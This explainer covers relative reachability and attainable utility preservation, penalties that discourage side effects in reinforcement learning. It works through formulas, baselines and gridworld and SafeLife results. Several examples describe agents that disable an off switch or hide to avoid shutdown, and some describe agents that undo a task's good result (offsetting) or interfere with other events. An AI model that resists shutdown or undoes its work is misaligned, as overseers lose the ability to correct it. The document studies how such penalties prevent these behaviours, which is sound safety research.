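# Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation: penalties for side effects in Markov decision processes

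## What is a side effect, and how can a penalty discourage it?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are methods for making an artificial agent finish its task without changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Each method subtracts a penalty from that reward, calculated by comparing what the agent could still achieve after acting with what it could have achieved otherwise. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. Alexander Turner proposed attainable utility preservation later that year and developed it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. Most of the experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used small simulated worlds.

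### The vase and the omelette

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, explains the idea with two robots. One is carrying boxes and breaks a vase by bumping into it. The robot could easily have gone around the vase, so breaking it is a side effect. The other robot is making an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect. The two events are physically similar because in both cases something brittle breaks and the robot cannot restore it. They differ in whether the task required the breakage, and a good method has to prevent the broken vase while still allowing the broken eggs.

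*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands on the most effective route, the robot will probably knock it over. Its reward function (the rule that assigns a number to each step) has no term for vases, and an agent of this kind will accept major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Better learning does not help, because the best possible behaviour under this reward function still breaks the vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term "side effects" to effects like this one, which would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible behaviour for the given reward function.

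A designer could penalise the robot for breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every such disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls explicit lists of safety constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". One difficulty is that constraints can have exceptions. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when it claps. The list also grows with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) starts from a goal such as curing one person's cancer, to which a designer adds a clause against killing anyone. A more powerful system then needs further clauses against imprisoning people, making them less happy, and so on, with no obvious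 end.

One appealing approach is to discourage change in general. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. Lindner and colleagues accept that as a coarse approximation but note that some impact is neutral or even positive, and a penalty based only on the size of a change suppresses this impact too.

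Robotics already had a general rule, one that needs no list, against doing anything that cannot be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, wrote it as a constraint for machines still learning how their world works. The machine may behave only in ways that would let it return to its home state with probability at least δ whenever its operators recall it. A helicopter that obeys the constraint while learning to fly can land safely with at least that probability at any moment. Eysenbach and colleagues had their agents learn to follow the rule by training one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do the task and another to restore the starting situation. Before each task action, the program estimates the prospects of a successful reset. If these fall below a threshold, it blocks the action and switches to the reset policy. In a small simulated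 world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent.

Both methods are sensible protection for a learner that might wreck itself. But a hard constraint of this kind, used as a general rule against side effects, forbids making an omelette. A cracked egg never becomes whole again, so the probability of return drops to zero, which is below any useful δ. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* that the constraint rules out the omelette no matter how high the reward for making it. They think constraints work well where the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, and are too inflexible otherwise.

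### Markov decision processes

The alternative is to penalize change, which requires a formula for the penalty. Researchers in this field describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, p, r, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ is p(s′ | s, a), and the reward for that step is r(s, a). The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A state describes both the agent and its surroundings. In the vase room, it includes where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. At each step, the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to the next state.

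In its simplest form, a policy assigns one action to every state, π(s) = a. The no-op action, ∅ ∈ A, has a special role in what follows; when the agent takes it, the agent does nothing for one step.

The attainable utility of a state is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from there, on average, if it pursued a given reward function r. Textbooks call the same quantity the optimal value:

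Vᵣ(s) = max over π of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over chance, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at the first step after s, the second, the third. The Q-value is the attainable utility that results from taking a particular action first and acting optimally afterwards:

Qᵣ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Vᵣ(s′)]

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot in a doorway can collect a single reward of 10 on its second step. The attainable utility of the doorway is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot idles for one step first, the Q-value of that no-op is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than the attainable utility.

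The reward function r need not be related to the agent's actual task. For example, one can compute how much reward a box-carrying robot could collect if its goal were to water the plants. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) builds its entire penalty from such auxiliary reward functions.

### Task reward minus a penalty

Nearly all proposals in this literature share one form, which Lindner and colleagues use to organise their survey. At each step t the agent receives

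r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ; bₜ)

in place of the task reward alone. The state sₜ is the one the world is actually in. The baseline bₜ is the state with which the formula compares it, for instance the state in which the agent started or the one that would have come about had it done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two as a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task. The agent then maximises the result as it would any other reward.

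Suppose each robot earns 50 for finishing its task and loses 1 per step, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the penalty is applied only once, at the end. The direct path through the vase takes 5 steps and the detour takes 7, so without a penalty the robot gets 45 for the direct path and 43 for the detour, and it breaks the vase. The cook also needs 5 steps, so it gets 45 for making the omelette and 0 for standing still. If a broken vase and a bowl of broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1, the first robot takes the detour when λ is above 2, and the cook still makes the omelette when λ is below 45. Any weight between 2 and 45 therefore produces the right behaviour in both cases. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite λ, which would make the cook stand still.

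Under this formula, an effect goes ahead when avoiding it would lose more task reward than the penalty takes away. The formula doesn't test whether the effect was necessary. This works as long as the deviation measure is reasonable. If the measure assigned 25 to the eggs and 1 to the vase, the agent would make the omelette only with λ below 1.8 and spare the vase only with λ above 2, so no single λ could achieve both.

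A designer therefore has to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight, and none of these choices is routine. For the deviation measure, Armstrong and Levinstein observe that a literal count of physical differences is useless, because everything an agent does or doesn't do rearranges particles across the whole future. They suggest tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers, and penalising the agent for shifting their probabilities. Distances of this type depend on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

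Even with a weighted penalty, a large enough task reward might outweigh any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore cap the task reward at a level that is not too hard to approach and leave the penalty uncapped. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight, λ, as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. They want designers to be able to correct such errors, and replacing a bad reward function is of little use if the agent has already smashed the equipment it would need under the new one.

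### Why one broken vase costs as much as a hundred

The old rule about undoing things translates directly into a deviation measure. The reachability of state y from state x expresses how surely, and with discounting how soon, the agent can get from one to the other:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes from x to y. The discount factor γ can differ from the one used for task reward. Reachability is 1 if x and y are the same state, and 0 if no policy leads from x to y. With γ = 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Reachability is also an attainable utility, for a goal whose only reward is 1 on arrival at y.

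The penalty that follows is called unreachability:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ)

With the starting state as the baseline, this is the rule from the earlier robotics work, but with a penalty instead of a prohibition. The cook can now make its omelette if λ is moderate. The penalty is about 0.10λ for a robot that could return to the starting state in ten steps, and λ for one that has broken a vase.

Unfortunately, a robot that has broken a hundred vases also receives a penalty of λ. Reachability cannot fall below 0, so the first irreversible act brings the penalty to its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose only task is to do nothing in a room with two vases. Once it has broken one, it can no longer return to the starting state, so breaking the other adds nothing to the penalty.

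The fault matters most for tasks that require something irreversible, which are the tasks where the penalty was supposed to improve on the constraint. In the cook example above, with λ at 10, an ordinary omelette earns 45 − 10 = 35. If sweeping a stack of plates off the counter saves one step, it earns the cook 46 − 10 = 36, so the cook does it. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect".

Experiments show the same failure. One of the test worlds that Leike and colleagues built is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still push it back. Either way, however, the agent ends up on the far side of the box,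 and the two can never both return to where they began. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum on both paths, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to take the longer one. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour in this world from 0 (box in the corner) to 1 (safe path), and agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 under every baseline tested.

Krakovna conceded in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that one could call this an artefact of a toy environment, but she thought it pointed to something important, that reversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement, while a box in a corner has lost all of it. The problem probably gets worse outside toy worlds. Barnett (2019) remarks in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* that every action in a complex environment is in some sense irreversible.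 An agent there would therefore receive the maximum penalty for almost anything it did, so the penalty would hardly help it choose between actions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, present relative reachability as the answer to this defect, since it considers how reachable all states remain and not only the baseline. Attainable utility preservation makes a similar comparison across many goals.

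### How the two proposals came about

The idea of comparing the world with one in which the agent does nothing came from a manuscript by Armstrong and Levinstein, dated 2015 and posted online in 2017. Their formula already subtracted a weighted penalty from a task utility, and they used a world in which nobody had managed to switch the AI on as the comparison. In June 2018 Krakovna and colleagues combined that comparison with the reachability idea from robotics and published the first version of relative reachability. Later that year, Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) introduced attainable utility preservation, which defines impact as change in an agent's ability to achieve goals and counts gains as well as losses. Barnett understands that Turner had not originally intended to generalise reachability, but the two measures were similar enough for one formula to cover both. The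 2019 revision of the Krakovna paper, retitled *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contains such a formula and tests both measures in the same gridworlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli released their own paper in 2019 and published it in 2020. It treats relative reachability as a special case of their method and compares the two in experiments.

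## How do the two measures turn a change into a number?

Where unreachability checks only the way back to the baseline, both measures add up differences over many states or goals.

### Relative reachability

Relative reachability uses the same R(x; y) as unreachability. An agent that knows how its world works can calculate it backwards from the target:

R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ · max over a of E[R(z; y)] when x ≠ y

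Here z is the state that follows x after action a. When γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R(x; y) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching y from x.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, average the loss of reachability over all states s:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

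|S| is the number of states. If s is harder to reach from the actual state sₜ than from the baseline bₜ, the shortfall goes into the sum. If s is easier to reach, the term is 0, so a gain in one place cannot make up for a loss in another.

The example world has three states. In A, the agent stands at the door and the vase is whole. Going around the vase leads to B, on the far side of the room, from which the agent can return to A. Going through the vase leads to C, where the vase is broken and which the agent cannot leave. The no-op leaves the agent in A, so A is the baseline. For brevity, we count only the first action. The task reward is 0.9 for going around the vase and 1 for going through it.

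With γ = 1, the agent can reach all three states from either A or B, so going around incurs no penalty. From C it can reach only C, which gives a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. Going through therefore yields 1 − 2λ/3 and going around yields 0.9, so the agent leaves the vase intact when λ exceeds 0.15.

Discounting adds a small penalty for reversible moves. From B, A is one step away, and C is two steps away instead of one. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for going around becomes (0.1 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.06, compared with 0.63 for going through.

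The average also partly fixes the problem that breaking a hundred vases drew the same penalty as breaking one. Suppose a state records only which of a room's n vases are broken, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. It can reach all 2ⁿ states at the start and 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them after breaking k vases. With γ = 1 and the starting state as baseline, the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase and 0.75 for two. Each additional vase raises the penalty, but the tenth adds only about 0.001.

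Krakovna and colleagues suggest that, instead of counting all states equally, a designer could give more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They also point out that discounted reachability measures only how long it takes to reach a state, so a state one step away counts as close even if the agent would lose a lot of reward by taking that step.

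### Attainable utility preservation

For this method, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns Q-values for each. Turner and colleagues then compare the action a with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent receives r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

In the three-state world, suppose one auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step spent in A and another gives 1 for each step spent in C. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the rewarded state forever gets a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

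| First action from A | Q for "be in A" | Q for "be in C" | Raw penalty | Penalty ÷ SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Around | 9.1 | 7.29 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 0.09 |
| Through | 1 | 9 | 9 + 0.9 = 9.9 | 0.55 |

SCALE is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. The agent goes around once λ exceeds about 0.22. When λ exceeds roughly 9.5, even the small penalty for going around outweighs the task reward, and the agent stays at the door.

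Dividing by SCALE makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. If the designer multiplied both reward functions by ten, the raw penalties and SCALE would all grow tenfold and the agent would behave as before. But adding 1 per step to both reward functions raises SCALE to 38.1 without changing the raw penalties. This moves the threshold for λ from 0.22 to 0.47, although the two goals have not really changed. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild action, which cancels both kinds of change.

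### One formula for both

Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties as weighted sums of differences in value:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(bₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

For relative reachability, x runs over states, Vₓ is the reachability of state x, each weight is 1/|S|, and f replaces negative numbers with 0. For attainable utility preservation, x runs over auxiliary reward functions, Vₓ is the attainable utility for x, each weight is 1 divided by either SCALE or the number of auxiliary functions, and f takes the absolute value. A designer can also swap the two versions of f.

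The penalty with Q-values fits this pattern when the auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state. The action and the no-op then give the same immediate reward, which cancels and leaves γ times the difference in attainable utility between the state after the action and the state after the no-op.

Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility preservation if there is one auxiliary reward function per state, each gives a reward of 1 on first arrival and nothing afterwards, and f ignores gains. The reward function "Be in A" does not meet these conditions because it gives a reward at every step, so its Q-value reaches 10, while a reachability cannot exceed 1. Turner and colleagues capped such Q-values at 1 to imitate relative reachability in their experiments.

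Both methods take the difference for each state or goal before adding up, because a single total would miss some damage. Krakovna and colleagues show this with empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over the future. If an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it loses some possible futures and gains others, so its empowerment could stay the same. A penalty on lost empowerment would then miss the loss of the sushi.

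Relative reachability takes much more computation than attainable utility preservation because it needs a value for every pair of states. A room where only 20 vases can vary, each intact or broken, has about a million states and so about a trillion pairs. In their gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues computed these values as the agent explored, updating after each move every pair of states that the move helped to connect. They consider the exact measure intractable in more complex environments and suggest averaging over a set of representative states instead. Attainable utility preservation needs one Q-function per auxiliary reward, which the agent can learn by ordinary trial and error while it learns its task.

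### Why count gains?

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more able to achieve things, as well as less able, because an agent that avoids shutdown would be hard to correct. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing, and that it can prevent this by hiding in the factory. Suppose also that an auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, with γ = 0.9. The no-op then has a value of 1, for the current step, and hiding has a value of 10. The absolute difference is 9, but a penalty on losses alone would be 0, because hiding only increases what the agent can achieve.

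Krakovna and colleagues warn that a penalty that counts gains as well as losses can impede desirable change more than a penalty on losses alone. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, which an impact penalty would discourage it from using. Neither choice of f distinguishes a welcome gain from a dangerous one, because the formula contains only the size and direction of the change.

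### Choosing the weight

Dividing PENALTY by SCALE gives λ a natural reference point. In most of the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal ended the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so PENALTY equals SCALE, and a goal worth 1 gives a net reward of 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their default of λ = 0.67. If λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

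This suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent begins to do its job. Turner and colleagues think this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. Lindner and colleagues are less confident, because if the designer lowers λ in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. For instance, if an agent does nothing above 1.4 and breaks the vase below 1.1, a designer who tries 2, 1.5 and 1 will never see the good behaviour between 1.1 and 1.4. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of a similar penalty during use, raising it after observed losses and lowering it when none occur.

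### Why random goals might protect the right one

In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. These rewards contain no information about what the designer wants, so it isn't obvious that preserving the agent's ability to earn them should help. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that remains able to pursue random goals may also remain able to pursue the correct one.

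A few random goals can stand in for the goal that nobody wrote down if attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. There is reason to hope they do, because goals share resources. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine makes it harder to produce anything it could have made. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in the gridworld where the agent can push a box into a corner. If the attainable utilities had been unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before drawing one that resembled "don't have side effects".

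The three-state world shows that this can fail. With "be in C" as the only auxiliary goal, the scaled penalties are 0.10 for going around and 0.11 for going through. The agent then breaks the vase at any λ below 9 and stays at the door at any λ above 9, so no weight makes it go around. The method works only if the randomly sampled auxiliary goals include some that the damage affects.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) tested the hope more directly. An agent acted for ten steps before the designer revealed its true goal. Its score combined the reward it had earned under that goal with its attainable utility from then on. Over 1,000 random goals that neither agent had seen, an agent with the penalty scored higher than one without it 78 per cent of the time in the box world. In a gridworld where the agent could bump into a pacing human,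 it scored higher only 49 per cent of the time, and the median difference was close to zero. The researchers did not know why the results differed between the two worlds.

The results were mixed, even though the hidden goals came from the same random distribution as the auxiliary ones, which made the test easier than the real problem. The penalized agent did far better than the unpenalized one on a hand-written goal that rewarded finishing the task without the side effect, but the method was designed for that case. When the signs of that goal's rewards were reversed, the penalized agent scored only slightly worse than the unpenalized one.

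The same paper gives a formal argument for keeping many goals attainable. If an agent will learn its true goal only later, it should weigh the reward it expects until then against the utility it could attain from that point on, averaged over its possible goals. The argument supports the general aim but does not yield the penalty formula, and the researchers say they have not derived any existing method from it.

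### The SafeLife study

The largest experiment used SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). In that game, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread far. A SafeLife agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward. Green patterns lie in its way but don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing, so a lower score is better.

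SafeLife has billions of states, too many for a separate random reward in each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore used a single auxiliary reward that a neural network had learned. Training took five million steps on most tasks:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the game.
2. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it, to squeeze every image into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
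3. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward.
4. It then learned the task with the penalty switched on, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty had no SCALE term.

The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They also tested a simple state-change penalty for each cell that differed from its starting value.

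| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, against the unpenalized agent | The state-change penalty, against attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
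| Create patterns, with random new cells | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because nothing in them changes without the agent, so counting changed cells is almost the same as computing the side-effect score. In the fourth task, cells appear at random, and the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. Wainwright and Eckersley had seen the same failure in their own tests, where such an agent preferred to destroy the sources of new cells. In this study, attainable utility preservation therefore had the advantage of working in a changing world while still earning reward, though it was not the best method for protecting green cells in every task.

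The percentages also varied between rounds of testing. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, eight at a time. In a second round on the easy creation task, with newly generated levels and the same settings, the penalized agent's side effects were just over half of the unpenalized agent's, compared with 27.8 per cent in the first round. The penalty still reduced side effects in the second round when every episode used a new level. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

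The researchers were surprised that one auxiliary reward was enough. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals, so the damage can be detected with almost any one of them. If so, agents with more auxiliary rewards should do at least as well, but those with four or eight did poorly. In the earlier gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects. The set-up may explain why the extra rewards didn't help here, though not why the agents did worse. The autoencoder still produced one number per image in this comparison, so the extra rewards were at most rescaled copies of the first and added no new goals.

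A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, cut side effects by 48 per cent in the task where new cells appeared at random, but only slightly in the other tasks. It is therefore hard to attribute the results to arbitrary goals in general. The penalized agent also learned some tasks faster than the unpenalized one, so the researchers wondered whether the penalty was partly guiding it through the task.

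No larger test of either method appears to have followed. Turner and colleagues returned to small gridworlds in 2022 and left SafeLife to future work. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used another small gridworld, in which an agent could smash vats on its route. Their penalty counted only decreases in the Q-values of random rewards. It raised the share of vats left intact in the basic level from 4 to over 99 per cent. In a level where a person was trapped in a vat, an agent without the penalty freed the person 99 per cent of the time, but only because the vat blocked the shortest path. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3 per cent, and the researchers had to add a separate reward for helping others to raise it again.

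## With what should the agent's effect be compared?

The choice of baseline made no difference in the three-state vase room. Nothing changes there unless the agent acts, and only its first action counted, so the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had skipped its last action were the same. These baselines differ once the world changes by itself or the agent has acted several times, and they then lead to different behaviour.

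### The starting state and interference

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The agent can then lower its penalty by preventing those changes, which researchers call interference.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent pushes the dish off the belt. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline counts this as a loss, so the agent pushes the dish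 off the belt.

### Never having acted, and offsetting

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by removing the dish.

This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another of the gridworlds, Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after the rescue the world differs from the baseline at every step, and the agent receives a penalty each time. It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. A smaller λ doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent has already collected its 50 and still gains by avoiding even a tiny penalty.

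### Skipping only the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent receives the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so the baseline includes the safe vase. The agent receives no penalty for the diner's meal, because the meal happens whether or not the agent takes its last action. Tong and colleagues still chose this baseline in 2025 for much the same reasons.

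On its own, however, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a moving belt. The vase is still whole immediately afterwards, so the agent receives little penalty. When the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its most recent action, so the agent receives no penalty then either.

The remedy is the inaction rollout. Starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, a model simulates a future in which the agent does nothing, and the penalty compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V in their formula with a discounted average along the rollout:

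RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s) + γVₓ(s¹) + γ²Vₓ(s²) + …]

Here s¹ and s² are the states after one and two no-ops. Let V be 1 while the agent can still keep the vase whole and 0 once it has broken, with γ = 0.9. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the values are 1, 1, 1, …, and their discounted average is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0, …, and their discounted average is 0.19. The loss is therefore 0.81, whereas without rollouts it would be 0. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at only one later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that step.

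Rollouts also affect the penalty for preventing shutdown. Suppose an agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.9, disabling the switch immediately has a Q-value of 10. A no-op has a Q-value of 9, because an agent pursuing that reward would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. In a rollout, the agent also does nothing on the next step, so the shutdown goes ahead and the penalty for preventing it is much larger.

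### The gridworld tests

In their 2019 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting and whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They tried eight values of the penalty weight λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer wanted. The results therefore show how each penalty performs with a well-chosen weight, but a real designer would have to choose the weight without such a score.

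The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Safe | Safe | Leaves the switch alone |
| Inaction | Safe | Mostly puts the vase back | Safe | Disables the switch if only losses count |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Not tested |

In Sushi, agents with the starting-state baseline scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty caused the harm. The unreachability penalty did not lead to interference, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, which kept the penalty at its maximum whatever the agent did.

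The Vase results with the inaction baseline depended on the measure. Relative reachability avoided offsetting if it ignored gains and had no discounting. From a world with a rescued vase, the agent can still reach every state it could have reached from the world with the broken one, so there is no penalty for offsetting to remove. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, which counts as a small loss. If gains count, the intact vase incurs a penalty. Attainable utility with only losses counted avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

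In the off-switch world, taken from Turner and colleagues, a shutdown ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. The researchers had no results for the stepwise baseline because their rollout method assumed a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome. They also note that the difference between counting losses and counting all changes disappears in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

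In a separate set of tests, Turner and colleagues started from their full method and changed one design choice at a time. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a pacing human (Damage), disabling an off switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on its belt (Offset) and stopping a pallet on its way to a human (Interference). All the agents except the ordinary learner and the version without rollouts planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

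| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full attainable utility preservation | None |
| Without a model or rollouts | Correction |
| With the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| With the inaction baseline | Offset |
| Counting only losses | Correction |
| Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and only losses | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

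The version of the paper reprinted in Turner's thesis gives the same results but omits the row for relative reachability. That row covers the 2018 form of the method, whose two failures match those caused by the inaction baseline and by counting only losses. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. In the thesis, Turner states flatly that it would pass, although the paper reports no such test. Krakovna and colleagues had already shown that relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passes in Sushi, Vase and Box, so the main case left to test is the off switch. The tests are good evidence about design choices, but they do not show that attainable utility is the better measure.

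With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna's agents left the off switch alone, but Turner's disabled it. The penalty weight may explain the difference, since Turner's agents also left the switch alone when their weight, λ, was above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues had tuned theirs.

### The open door

With either relative reachability or attainable utility, the stepwise baseline had passed every gridworld test that either group gave it, provided the penalty used rollouts and, in tests involving shutdown, counted gains. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case where it fails. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

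When the agent opens the door, the inaction rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty before the vase breaks. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one. If the penalty for the vase is 5 and the step needed to close the door loses the agent 1, the agent loses 5 by walking off and 6 by closing the door. It therefore walks off, and the vase breaks. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a house whose door was never opened, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

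*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post Krakovna wrote under the username Vika, gives a more alarming example. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car then keeps rolling unless the agent brakes. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian on the crossing. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake and may even penalize braking.

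Both failures come from the feature that protected the rescued vase. The stepwise baseline includes the effects of everything the agent has already done, so the agent has no incentive to undo any of them, including effects it should undo.

### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues went back to the inaction baseline and gave it a firmer justification. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. Their method pays the agent for remaining able to do so. At each step it imagines that the current task might end and a new one begin from the current state. The new task is to reach some goal state, with every state equally likely to be the goal. The extra reward is

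λ · D(sₜ) · (1/|S|) · Σᵢ E[γⁿ]

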